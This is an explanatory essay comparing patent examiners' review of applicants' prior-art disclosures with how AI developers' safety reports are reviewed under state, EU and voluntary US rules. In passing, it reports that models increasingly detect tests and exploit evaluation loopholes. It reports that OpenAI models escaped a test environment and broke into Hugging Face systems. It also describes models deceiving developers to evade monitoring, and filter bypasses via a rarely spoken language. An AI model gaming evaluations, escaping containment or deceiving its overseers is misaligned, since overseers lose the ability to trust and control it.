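# What Patent Examination Teaches about AI Developers' Safety Self-Reports

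## How patent applications and AI safety reports are reviewed

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, generally for up to 20 years. In the United States, an inventor applies to the Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), where an examiner decides whether the invention meets the legal requirements. The applicant must describe the invention and disclose any earlier work it knows of that could defeat the application. The examiner then searches for other earlier work. Patents printed since January 2001 mark the items the examiner added, which gives researchers a large public record of what self-interested applicants disclose and what examiners find on their own.

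AI developers go through a looser review than patent applicants. They test their own models for dangerous abilities, publish the results and describe their safeguards. Governments, researchers and customers must then decide how much to believe. In both settings, the party that knows most about the thing under review wants it to pass. The patent record is therefore worth studying for anyone who has to rely on a developer's account of its own product, although the resemblance has limits, some of them serious.

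Patent examination is a much larger operation than the review of AI safety reports. According to GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2025), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog agency, the USPTO received about 527,000 new applications in fiscal year 2024 and granted about 365,000 patents. It employed 8,944 examiners at the end of that year.

### One application, from filing to grant

Suppose a small carmaker applies for a patent with two claims. Both claims come from *The patent examination process* (Smith, 2024), a set of USPTO training slides. The carmaker, its paperwork and the example's ending are fictional, added to connect the steps.

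The application contains drawings, claims and a specification, which describes the invention and how to make and use it. Each claim is a single sentence that defines what the owner could stop others from doing. The carmaker's fabric-top claim covers a vehicle with four wheels, a top made of fabric and a seat. Its heated-wheel claim covers the same vehicle with a heated steering wheel. Examiners read claims as broadly as the words reasonably allow in light of the specification, so a claim whose words also fit something much older would still be rejected even if the drawings show a modern car.

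The examiner compares the claims with prior art, which consists of earlier patents, publications, uses or sales that can show a claimed invention is not new or is obvious. Smith explains that prior art includes anything publicly available before the application's effective filing date, plus US patent documents that others had effectively filed by then. It can be in any language or format, including a thesis, blog post, video or library book.

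USPTO's *Duty of Disclosure, Candor, and Good Faith* sets out the duty of candor that the carmaker owes the office. The carmaker meets that duty by filing an information disclosure statement (IDS), a form that lists prior art for the examiner. Suppose it lists only a book about Conestoga wagons, the cloth-covered freight wagons of early America. USPTO's *Information Disclosure Statement*, a chapter of the examiners' manual, states that an applicant need not search for prior art and that listing a document is not an admission that it matters. Filing the form early costs nothing extra. After the examiner has issued a first decision, the applicant must pay a fee, certify that the item came to light only in the last three months, or do both. Once the applicant has paid the fee for issuing the patent, the office will not consider the form.

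The examiner has to consider every properly listed document, but the manual only requires treating it like any other document found in a search. If the applicant has no translation of a foreign-language document at hand, it may supply just a short explanation of the document's relevance. The manual quotes a federal appeals court's remark from 2000 that an examiner's understanding of such a document is generally limited to what the applicant wrote about it. Similarly, readers of AI safety reports can often see only a summary of the evidence.

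Patent applicants do not choose their examiners. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Empirical Scholarship on the Prosecution Process at the PTO*, write that the office routes each application to a group of eight to fifteen examiners in the same technical field, and the group's supervisor then picks one at random. Supervisors told Lemley and Sampat (2008), in *Examiner Characteristics and the Patent Grant Rate*, that they assigned some applications based on examiners' workload and familiarity with a technology. Neither account describes supervisors judging an application's merits before assigning it.

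The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nature of examination* (2012) requires the examiner to make "a thorough investigation of the available prior art". In the carmaker's case, the examiner finds an article on a 1957 convertible with a cloth top and another on a sport utility vehicle (SUV) with a hard top and a heated steering wheel.

A claim fails the test for novelty if one earlier document contains every element of it. The wagon has four wheels, a cloth top and a seat, and a vehicle is anything that carries people or goods, so the fabric-top claim fails. The heated-wheel claim passes because the wagon has no steering wheel. It must also pass the test for obviousness, in which the examiner may combine documents and decides whether a person of ordinary skill in the field, here probably a vehicle technician, would have found the step obvious before the filing date. A technician would have had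 no reason to put a heated steering wheel on a wagon, which has neither a steering wheel nor electrical power. The heated-wheel claim would therefore have stood if the examiner had worked only from the carmaker's list.

Given what the examiner found, the claim fails. The convertible has an ordinary steering wheel, the SUV article describes a heated one that keeps the driver's hands warm, and a technician who knew of both would have had good reason to combine them. It is reasonable to ask whether a carmaker could have been unaware of heated steering wheels, but the list of citations would not show whether it was.

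The examiner now writes an office action, a letter that rejects both claims and must explain why. Frakes and Wasserman point out that the law presumes in the applicant's favor, so an examiner who cannot find and explain grounds for refusal in the time allotted must grant the patent. The applicant must answer every objection or lose the application. Suppose the carmaker narrows its claim by adding a controller that switches on the steering wheel's heater whenever the driver opens the fabric top. The examiner searches again, finds nothing like it, and allows the claim.

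If the examiner had still objected, the next letter would have been a "final" rejection. The applicant can still pay to continue the examination, or appeal to a panel of three administrative judges and then to the courts. Lemley and Sampat followed 9,960 applications filed in January 2001 and found that 70.5 percent had become patents by June 2008. Applicants had abandoned 27.3 percent, some because they could not overcome a rejection and others for unrelated reasons such as the firm closing. The grant rate understates what examiners do, because most patents change before they are issued, and much of the examiners' effect is to narrow claims. Examiners also make mistakes. GAO reports that, by the USPTO's own figures for fiscal 2023, 84 percent of patents met all four of the main legal requirements.

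Outsiders can also take part. A rival carmaker could send the patent office a published document with a short note on its relevance, if it did so before the examiner allowed the claims and within the period the statute sets.

### The list of citations on the front page

When the patent issues, its front page carries a list of the prior art on record. The carmaker's would look roughly like this:

- Book on Conestoga wagons
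- Article on a 1957 convertible with a cloth top \*
- Article on a sport utility vehicle with a heated steering wheel \*

\* cited by examiner

The USPTO announced the asterisk in its *Advance Notice of Change to "References Cited" on the Front Page* in November 2000. Before the change, officials who wanted to know where citations came from had to go through application files by hand. The office expected the asterisk to help it decide whether its disclosure rules needed changing.

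The asterisk shows who put a document on the record, not how much the document mattered. The fabric-top claim failed because of the wagon book, but the book has no asterisk. The applicant had already listed it, and examiners do not normally list such documents again. If a document is on both lists, the office prints it once, as the examiner's citation. Documents from an outsider's formal protest also have no asterisk, so a missing asterisk does not prove that the applicant supplied the document.

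In a recent pilot, the USPTO ran an AI search before the examiner's own search and sent the applicant up to ten documents, ranked by relevance. The patent lists those documents only if the examiner or the applicant later cites them, and the list doesn't show that the AI tool found them.

### What AI developers write

AI developers produce several kinds of document with overlapping names. A model card is a developer's published account of a model's uses, test results, risks and safeguards. Researchers proposed the format in 2019, when most models did one narrow job. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) notes that the original template has a place for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety tests and risk assessments. Developers of the largest models have mostly moved to longer documents, which many call system cards. These serve the same purpose for a major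 release and usually also cover the filters and monitoring around the model.

A safety framework describes how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A risk report gives the developer's overall judgment of how much danger its models pose with the current safeguards in place.

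A safety case is the most demanding of these documents because it has to reach a conclusion. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power relied on the method long before AI developers adopted it. Bengio and colleagues describe an episode that shows why one is needed. In 2025, several companies could not rule out, from pre-release tests, that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and they released the models with extra safeguards. A very short safety case for such a release, with invented figures, might read as follows.

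- Claim: offering this model through the company's own website does not give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon.
- Argument: the model may know enough to help, but a filter blocks dangerous requests. A novice would need many answers, and the company closes an account after three blocked requests.
- Evidence: the filter stopped 4,960 of 5,000 dangerous test requests. Fifty hired testers spent 1,000 hours trying to get past it, and none came away with a full set of instructions.

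Laying the case out this way shows a reviewer which parts to test. The filter misses 0.8 percent of dangerous requests. If each attempt were independent, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 55 percent chance of getting at least one through. The case therefore depends heavily on closing accounts, but the evidence doesn't cover how easily a banned user can open a new one. A reviewer who managed to open one after a ban would undermine this claim, roughly as the article on the SUV undermined the heated steering wheel claim. The claim also covers only use through the website, not theft of the model.

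Unlike an invention under patent examination, an AI model can also behave differently when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A developer can therefore report its results honestly and still be wrong about the model.

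### Who reviews these documents, and with what power

The developer normally decides whether to release a model. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test some models before release under voluntary agreements. They can tell the developer what they found but cannot stop the launch. Private auditors and research organizations negotiate their terms with the developer, and in a few cases they work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They can influence the developer through what they are free to publish and because the developer wants their approval. Academics, journalists and users mostly see a model only after release, when they can embarrass the company or switch to a competitor.

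The European Commission has stronger powers under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine providers that don't comply. But it does not approve models before release the way a patent examiner approves claims. Bengio and colleagues say that most risk management in the industry is voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions are beginning to turn some practices into law.

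Patent examiners can refuse an application, but the applicant's obligation to answer objections may matter as much. An applicant who ignores an objection loses the application, whereas an AI developer can often ignore an outside finding without consequence. Dhar and colleagues note that independent findings can go uninvestigated when there is no channel for receiving them. They want developers to name a team responsible for responding and to publish deadlines for its responses. They also propose a standard field in evaluation reports, similar to the patent asterisk, that names any outside assessor, the risk examined and the result. That field is empty in their sample reports for two small open models, OLMo 2 and Qwen3.

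The table pairs parts of patent review with parts of AI safety report review. The pairings still need to be tested, and any of them may fit badly.

| Patent examination | Review of AI safety reports |
|---|---|
| Patent claim | Safety claim |
| Prior art | Adverse evidence: test results, incidents or research that count against the safety claim |
| Information disclosure statement | Adverse evidence that the developer reports itself |
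| Examiner's search | Independent testing |
| Examiner citation | A problem that a reviewer found and added to the record |
| Amendment after a rejection | Stronger safeguards or a narrower release after an objection |

The largest difference is that prior art is mostly public, while the developer holds most of the evidence about a model. An examiner who doubts an applicant's list of prior art can search for more without asking anyone. A reviewer who doubts a system card can test the released product, but usually needs the developer's consent to access internal test records or an unreleased model.

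## What applicants and AI developers are required to disclose

The fictional carmaker listed one book about wagons and left the examiner to find the articles on the convertible and the SUV. Whether it broke any rule depends on what its people knew. US patent law requires them to disclose damaging information they know about, but not to search for it. The new laws for AI developers do almost the opposite. Large developers must test their models, by methods they choose, and publish a summary of the results. They mostly have no duty to disclose damaging information they know about that those tests did not cover.

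### The US patent duty

The duty comes from a regulation that patent lawyers call Rule 56. It binds individuals, not corporations, although a corporation can lose rights because of what its people did. eCFR's *Duty to disclose information material to patentability*, the government's regularly updated text of the regulation, applies the duty to the inventors, the attorneys or agents who handle the application, and anyone else who is substantively involved and connected to the inventor or owner. USPTO guidance excludes typists and clerks. An engineer who helped invent the carmaker's vehicle may therefore have to disclose the SUV article, but a salesman who drove the SUV and had no part in the application does not.

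The USPTO (2021) explained in a notice in its official gazette that it had worded the rule so that the duty applies only when a person knows the information is material, meaning important enough to the decision that it must be disclosed. Having seen a document is not enough. An engineer who read the SUV article ten years ago and never connected it with the new car has not broken the rule. This makes the rule hard to enforce, because an accuser has to show what somebody understood as well as what was in the files.

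However, an attorney or applicant who has notice of apparently material information cannot ignore it to avoid the duty of disclosure, according to a 2001 appeals court decision quoted in the guidance. The introduction to the patent office's manual chapter on the subject, USPTO's *Duty of Disclosure*, adds that in 2022 the office stressed a related "duty of reasonable inquiry", particularly regarding what applicants tell, or hear from, other agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

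The definition of "material" has three parts. The information must not be cumulative, so a second article about the same heated steering wheel would not count. It must then do at least one of these things:

- It establishes, alone or with other information, a *prima facie* case that a claim is unpatentable. That means the information would compel an examiner who has not yet heard any rebuttal to conclude, on the balance of probabilities, that the claim fails.
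- It refutes, or is inconsistent with, a position the applicant takes when arguing for the patent or answering an objection.

Together, the convertible and SUV articles meet the *prima facie* test because they made the heated-wheel claim obvious. The inconsistency test also covers information that isn't prior art. Suppose the carmaker tells the examiner that ordinary heated steering wheels are useless in open cars because the heat escapes, but its engineer has a test report showing that they work well. The public has never seen the report, so it isn't prior art, but the engineer must disclose it because it contradicts the carmaker's argument. An AI developer's unpublished test results would be the closest equivalent to this report.

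The guidance gives other examples of information that may be material, including earlier sales, disputes over who the inventor was, and statements made in litigation. Applicants need not submit evidence in their favor, such as commercial success. When they are unsure whether something is material, the office advises them to consider submitting it.

Courts apply a narrower test when someone accuses a patent owner of deceiving the patent office. Since the 2011 *Therasense* ruling, they have generally asked whether the office would have refused the claim if it had known about the withheld information. The office proposed adopting the courts' test in 2016, but its regulation still used the broader one in June 2026. An applicant can therefore break the office's rule by withholding something that a court would not consider material.

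The duty lasts until the patent issues or the applicant gives up the claim or the application, so it continues after the examiner has allowed the claims. People must also correct earlier statements that they learn are inaccurate. The guidance cites a patent practitioner whom the office suspended for four years for not correcting the record after he learned that a declaration he had filed was inaccurate. After the patent issues, the owner has no general duty to report new discoveries, but the duty applies again if the office reexamines the patent.

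Two further provisions affect how much the office relies on this duty. The office treats the duty as satisfied if its own examiner cited the information and nobody acted in bad faith, so a good search can make up for an applicant's oversight. An examiner who has reason to think the applicant holds useful information can also demand it, even if it is not material. In the guidance's example, a drug company tells the FDA how it makes a drug and later applies to patent the manufacturing process. The examiner can ask for the FDA submission to check whether the process was new.

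In the United States, a finding of inequitable conduct (deceiving the patent office) can make the whole patent unenforceable. The European and Japanese systems have no comparable threat and rely more on the examiner's search than on applicants' fear of being caught. The European Patent Convention's rules ask applicants to describe the background art they know of that would be useful to the examiner. Applicants who rely on an earlier filing elsewhere must also submit that office's search results, and can lose the application if they ignore a reminder. But withholding a known document is not among the Convention's grounds for revoking a patent. Japan requires applicants to name relevant publications they know of, and an examiner can refuse an application if they don't, but the omission is not a ground for invalidating a patent once it is granted.

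### What AI developers must publish

Three US states have passed similar laws on the most capable AI models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the amendments as aligning the act with California's law. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, with duties that begin in stages from January 2027.

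All three laws apply to developers of "frontier models", those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The laws concern catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. The laws do not cover a chatbot that harms many people in separate incidents by giving them bad medical advice.

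A large developer must publish two kinds of document. The first is its safety framework, which must cover how the company tests for dangerous abilities, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased models from theft. The company writes the framework itself and must comply with it. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. California requires the framework to describe how the company "approaches" these subjects. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them.

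The other document is a transparency report, due no later than the release of a new or substantially modified model. Some of the required content is trivial, such as the developer's web address and the languages the model supports. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments under the framework, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. The developer may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but it must keep the original for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of material it removed and why.

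That requirement to report results is the main way these laws make developers disclose bad news. If a developer's framework calls for a biological weapons test and the model does alarmingly well, the developer cannot leave the result out, although it writes the summary itself.

### What goes only to government

The states receive some information that the public does not. Large developers must send them a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company, every three months or on another schedule. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have made these assessments public, but the state's Office of Emergency Services now receives the summaries in confidence. A California State Assembly analysis lists this change among several late amendments that softened the bill.

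Incident reports are confidential too. California gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In all three states, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The states will eventually publish anonymized summaries, which California must begin producing in January 2027.

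The short deadlines matter less than the definition of an incident, which is the same in all three laws. It covers:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if death or bodily injury results
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

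So a developer need not report stolen model weights under this heading if nobody is hurt. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply. OpenAI had opposed the law, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company asked for a tougher version that August. Rule 56 has no such gap, because information can be material long before a bad patent harms anyone.

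### Europe's code and the White House accord

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with binding duties in the AI Act. A developer that signs its safety chapter gives the European Commission's AI Office its full safety framework and a report on each covered model. It publishes summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks. Deadlines for a first incident report depend on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model (even if nobody has been hurt), ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

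The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's name for AI in general, is much looser. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026, and that its commitments are voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by company boards, and reports that the White House was considering making them binding. The outside auditors may learn a great deal, but the accord is voluntary and so creates no legal duty to share what they learn with anyone else.

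| | California, New York and Illinois | EU Code of Practice | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published** | Safety framework; report on each new model | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | No legal duty |
| **Government only** | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Full framework and model reports; incident reports | No legal duty |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days in California, 72 hours in the other two; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No legal deadline |
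| **False or misleading statements** | Barred if material, unless made in good faith and reasonable | The AI Act allows fines for misleading answers to the Commission's requests | No specific bar |
| **Unfavorable results** | Summary of results from tests under the developer's framework | Results go to the regulator, with updates if the case for release is undermined | No legal duty |

### Bad news from outside the planned tests

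The invented safety case for a biological weapons filter shows how far these duties fall short of Rule 56. The filter stopped 4,960 of 5,000 dangerous requests. Suppose an engineer working on translation later notices that 300 of 1,000 such requests get through when written in a rarely spoken language, and tells the colleague writing the system card.

Under a rule like the patent office's, the colleague would have to disclose the finding because it is inconsistent with the company's argument that the filter blocks dangerous requests, and nothing already in the report covers it. The rule would apply even though the engineer found it by accident while doing something else.

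SB 53 requires the company to summarize the results of assessments conducted under its framework, and this test was not one of them. The company is still barred from making materially false or misleading statements. A writer who knew about the 300 failures would struggle to defend "Users cannot get past our filter" as honest and reasonable. "The filter stopped 99.2 percent of dangerous requests in our test" is true, but it is unclear whether a court would call it misleading because of what the writer left out. The company's lawyers could make a respectable argument either way.

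Legislators have drafted rules that cover omissions. A *Guide to the RAISE Act* explains that New York's original bill would have barred developers from knowingly making misleading statements or "omissions" in safety documents. The amended act has no such wording. Legislators may have dropped it deliberately, or it may have been lost when they replaced New York's text with California's. A separate Illinois bill would make it a violation to omit a material fact from certain certifications, but SB 315 has no similar clause.

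When a law bans misleading statements but doesn't require developers to volunteer bad news, saying less can be safer. A developer that discusses an awkward finding at length gives the attorney general more statements to check than one that never mentions it. The effect may be modest, because the required summaries limit how much a developer can leave out and the good-faith exception protects honest mistakes. But it still discourages disclosure, whereas Rule 56 makes failing to disclose an offense.

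There is a decent case for the legislators' caution. It is usually easy to see what would defeat a patent claim. Safety claims are often vaguer, and a developer that runs thousands of tests will have many results that look bad to somebody. Publishing all of them would bury the important ones, and some would help attackers. The translation finding, for example, is close to a set of instructions for beating the filter. These are good reasons not to copy Rule 56 word for word, but weaker reasons to have no disclosure duty at all. A developer could report such findings to a regulator in confidence, as it already does with incidents, and the duty could be limited to evidence that contradicts a claim the developer has chosen to make.

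Europe's code comes closest to that. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU code, OpenAI says it documents why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. For models subject to the AI Act, OpenAI commits to updating its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". The filter failures could well qualify. This duty also continues after release, whereas the duty to volunteer prior art largely ends when the patent issues. New York could add similar duties without a new law, because the RAISE Act lets the state's AI office consider additional reporting requirements.

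### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

A big practical advantage of requiring developers to follow their own frameworks is that outsiders can sometimes check compliance by comparing two public documents. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, did this with OpenAI. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) report that the group alleged OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year.

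OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, names four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For all but manipulation, it defines three tiers of increasing danger. A model in tier 2 for loss of control, for example, can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. But OpenAI assigned no tiers when it released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Nolan and Forlini found no sections in the system cards corresponding to the four categories.

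OpenAI told them it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Under that framework, it had rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level. OpenAI said the newer document explains how its practices align with legal requirements.

The framework does not unconditionally commit OpenAI to publishing a tier number for every model. According to the framework, the company estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and most of the loss-of-control tiers "remain exploratory". Readers of the system cards could also learn a good deal about cyber risk from the Preparedness rating, even though it uses a different scale.

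The apparent lack of a loss-of-control assessment is harder to explain. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control, so the older ratings cannot fill the gap. In the newer framework, OpenAI says it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, reviews the tiers for each category before accepting the remaining risk, and publishes details of its assessments when a model launches. If OpenAI did make that estimate, SB 53 required a summary of the result. Otherwise, the company has to argue that the estimate was not appropriate or practicable for three releases in a row, including two that came after its own models had broken out of a test environment. The Midas Project seems to have the stronger argument here, unless the assessment appears elsewhere in OpenAI's published reports.

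The two sides had a similar dispute in February over the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards because of the model's high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and that it believed the model could not. OpenAI conceded to Fortune (2026) that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous".

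Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and no action over the September complaint had become public by early December 2026. Meanwhile, the dispute has given every developer a reason to put more phrases like "where appropriate and practicable" in its framework, because a company can't be fined for breaking a commitment it didn't make. New York's requirement for detail may counteract this a little when it takes effect.

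### Who can check the rest

Someone would have needed to see inside the company to find the engineer's 300 filter failures, because comparing public documents would not have exposed them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven colleagues, describes SB 53 as an attempt to combine the two kinds of scrutiny. Companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify what they say. The report argues that AI is changing too fast for legislators to be confident about detailed rules now, and that this approach will generate evidence for better laws later.

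So far, California relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but gives it no express power to inspect a model or demand the full assessment behind a summary. A patent examiner can at least require an applicant to supply information. Singer and his coauthors say that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also disclose in their report that one author has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic, and that an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves may matter to readers because the report advises California on how to regulate those companies.

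Illinois has gone further with a law that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state senate passed it, bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars the developer from making payment depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

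The audit covers compliance with the transparency rules, including the bar on misleading statements, so an auditor could compare a system card with what its writers knew. If the auditor found the engineer's message about the filter, the auditor would have to decide whether publishing the 99.2 percent figure without it was misleading. If the auditor decided it wasn't, and the company's framework did not require the company to consider such evidence, the company could continue to say nothing about the 300 failures.

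## Who supplies the citations in US patents

Since 2001, the USPTO has printed an asterisk beside examiner citations, which earlier patents mixed with applicant citations. Researchers can now count the two separately and roughly measure what the duty to disclose produces.

*Patent citations as a measure of knowledge flows* (Alcácer and Gittelman, 2006) found that examiners had inserted two-thirds of the citations on the average patent and every citation on 40 percent of patents. A more detailed earlier draft, *How do I know what you know?* (2004), used the front pages of all 442,839 ordinary invention patents that the USPTO granted between January 2001 and late August 2003. Those patents cited 5.4 million earlier US patents. The count leaves out articles, books and foreign patents, so the fictional carmaker's patent, which cites one book and two articles, would have counted as having no citations.

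Only 8 percent of the patents had no examiner citations, and on about 70 percent the examiner supplied at least half the citations. But the draft also correctly reports that examiners supplied only 40 percent of all the citations in the data.

### Why the average matters

Consider three invented patents:

| Patent | Applicant citations | Examiner citations | Examiner share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door hinge | 0 | 5 | 100% |
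| Water pump | 2 | 4 | 66.7% |
| Drug | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| **All citations pooled** | 97 | 14 | **12.6%** |
| **Average of the three shares** | | | **57.2%** |

The pooled figure is the examiners' 14 citations divided by the total of 111, which is the chance that a citation picked at random came from an examiner. The other figure is the average of the three percentages, which is the share of the list you can expect to come from the examiner if you pick a patent at random. The drug company's long list dominates the pooled figure but counts for only a third of the average.

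The average is the better guide for someone deciding how far to rely on a single applicant's list. It has a weakness of its own, which is that a patent with one citation gets as much weight as a patent with a hundred. Neither figure reflects how much a document matters, and a long list may contain nothing that the examiner uses, a possibility that Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat (2010) tested in *Do Applicant Patent Citations Matter?*

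The real patents in Alcácer and Gittelman's data cited 12.2 earlier patents on average, which works out to about five from the examiner and seven from the applicant. *Smoothing the lies* (Azagra-Caro, Mattsson and Perruchas, 2010) found that examiners add the same number of citations whether or not the applicant lists any. If that holds generally, a high examiner share mainly shows that the applicant listed few documents, not that the examiner found unusually many. In the table, the examiners added four or five documents each time, but their share ranged from 5 to 100 percent.

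Sorting the known faults of AI models by who reported them requires the same choice of averages. One developer with a very long system card could supply most of the entries, even if most others had reported almost nothing.

### Which applicants leave the search to the examiner

Alcácer, Gittelman and Sampat (2009), in *Applicant and examiner citations in U.S. patents*, extended the count to all patents granted from 2001 through 2003. Examiners supplied 63 percent of the citations on the average patent, and again supplied every citation on 40 percent of patents. The examiner share was highest for foreign applicants, and it was higher in electronics, communications and computing than in other fields.

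Most of the variation came from differences between firms. Companies that applied for many patents tended to have higher examiner shares, and a substantial number of firms received patents without listing any citations themselves. This is a little surprising, because large applicants have experienced patent lawyers. In their 2004 draft, Alcácer and Gittelman expected experienced firms to leave examiners less to add, but they found no effect either way in a sample of 1,500 patents, and none for foreign firms. The 2009 result deserves more weight because the 2004 statistical model mostly compared patents belonging to the same owner, which gave it little chance of detecting differences between owners.

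The most likely reason for the pattern is that firms want patents for different purposes. ACC Docket's *Duty of Disclosure for Patent Applicants*, an article for in-house lawyers, says that searching for prior art can be crucial for a company that wants the strongest possible protection for an important new technology. A company that wants as many patents as possible in a crowded field would do better to spend the money on more applications. That would fit the high share of citations that examiners supply for the largest applicants. Foreign applicants may also be following habits from their home countries, where applicants are rarely penalized for not disclosing prior art.

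In *When Do Applicants Search for Prior Art?*, Sampat (2010) found that applicants contributed a surprisingly low share of the citations to earlier patents, and that this share differed starkly between fields. Within a field, and even within a single firm, applicants contributed more prior art for their more important inventions. Sampat concludes that the incentive to search depends on why the applicant wants the patent.

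Alcácer and Gittelman quote a patent attorney who described one such incentive at a 1999 public hearing. The attorney's worst moments came when trying to license a patent, when the other side produced an unfamiliar document that proved it invalid. It is much better to find that document while the examiner can still consider it, but the search is worth paying for only if the patent is valuable enough for somebody to attack. Relatedly, ACC Docket reports that the more citations a patent makes, the more likely its owner is to pay the fees that keep it in force.

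Sampat also found that applicants routinely failed to identify even their own earlier patents. These omissions look more like a failure to check than an attempt to deceive. A company can find out what it owns, but an engineer in one division may not know about a patent that another division obtained years earlier. Hiding the company's own patents would also make little sense, because an examiner can search for them by the company's name.

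That is not very reassuring for people who rely on self-reports. Information in a company's own files may never reach the examiner if the company doesn't pay someone to look for it. The engineer who found 300 failures in the AI developer's filter told the colleague writing the system card, but in a large company the two might never have spoken.

### How the lists have changed

The 63 percent figure describes patents more than 20 years old, and applicants' habits have changed a good deal since. *Patent citations reexamined* (Kuhn, Younge and Marco, 2020) found that in recent years 46.8 percent of all references came from fewer than 5 percent of patents, each citing more than 100 documents. It also found that the average patent had become considerably less similar in technology to the patents it cited.

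ACC Docket attributes the growth to "cross-citing", in which a company with a group of related applications copies the references from each one into all the others. In the article's example, a company with ten related applications would spend up to $17,500 a year copying everything. Having a lawyer read 200 references and submit only the relevant ones would cost about $24,000. Copying is also safer, because courts and the patent office had never penalized an applicant merely for citing a document that turned out to be irrelevant. An applicant who leaves out a document risks being accused of deceit.

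Cross-citing, or copying citations between related applications, makes applicants look better informed than they are. Suppose an examiner finds a document while reviewing one of 20 related applications, and the applicant copies it into the other 19. The record could then show one examiner citation and 19 applicant citations, although the applicant didn't find the document. ACC Docket reports that in a family of 20 patents, a reference on one patent also appears on 13 members, on average.

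Few applications come with very long lists. According to USPTO's *Setting and adjusting patent fees during fiscal year 2025* (2024), applicants list fewer than 25 items in about 77 percent of applications, more than 50 in about 13 percent, and more than 200 in about 4 percent. Occasionally they list tens of thousands. The office complained that many large submissions contain clearly irrelevant or repetitive material. Since January 2025 it has charged applicants $200 when their running total passes 50 items, rising to $500 above 100 and $800 above 200.

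Applicants seem to have responded. In *Pay to Cite*, a post on a patent law blog, Crouch (2026) reports that the number of references applicants submit fell "tremendously" over the following 16 months. He expects it to keep falling, because patents issue long after applicants file their lists.

Part of that fall may not have reduced what examiners considered. When an application continues an earlier one, the examiner considers the documents from the earlier file anyway. The office prints them on the new patent only if the applicant submits them again. Resubmitted documents count toward the fee, so an applicant can save money by leaving them out.

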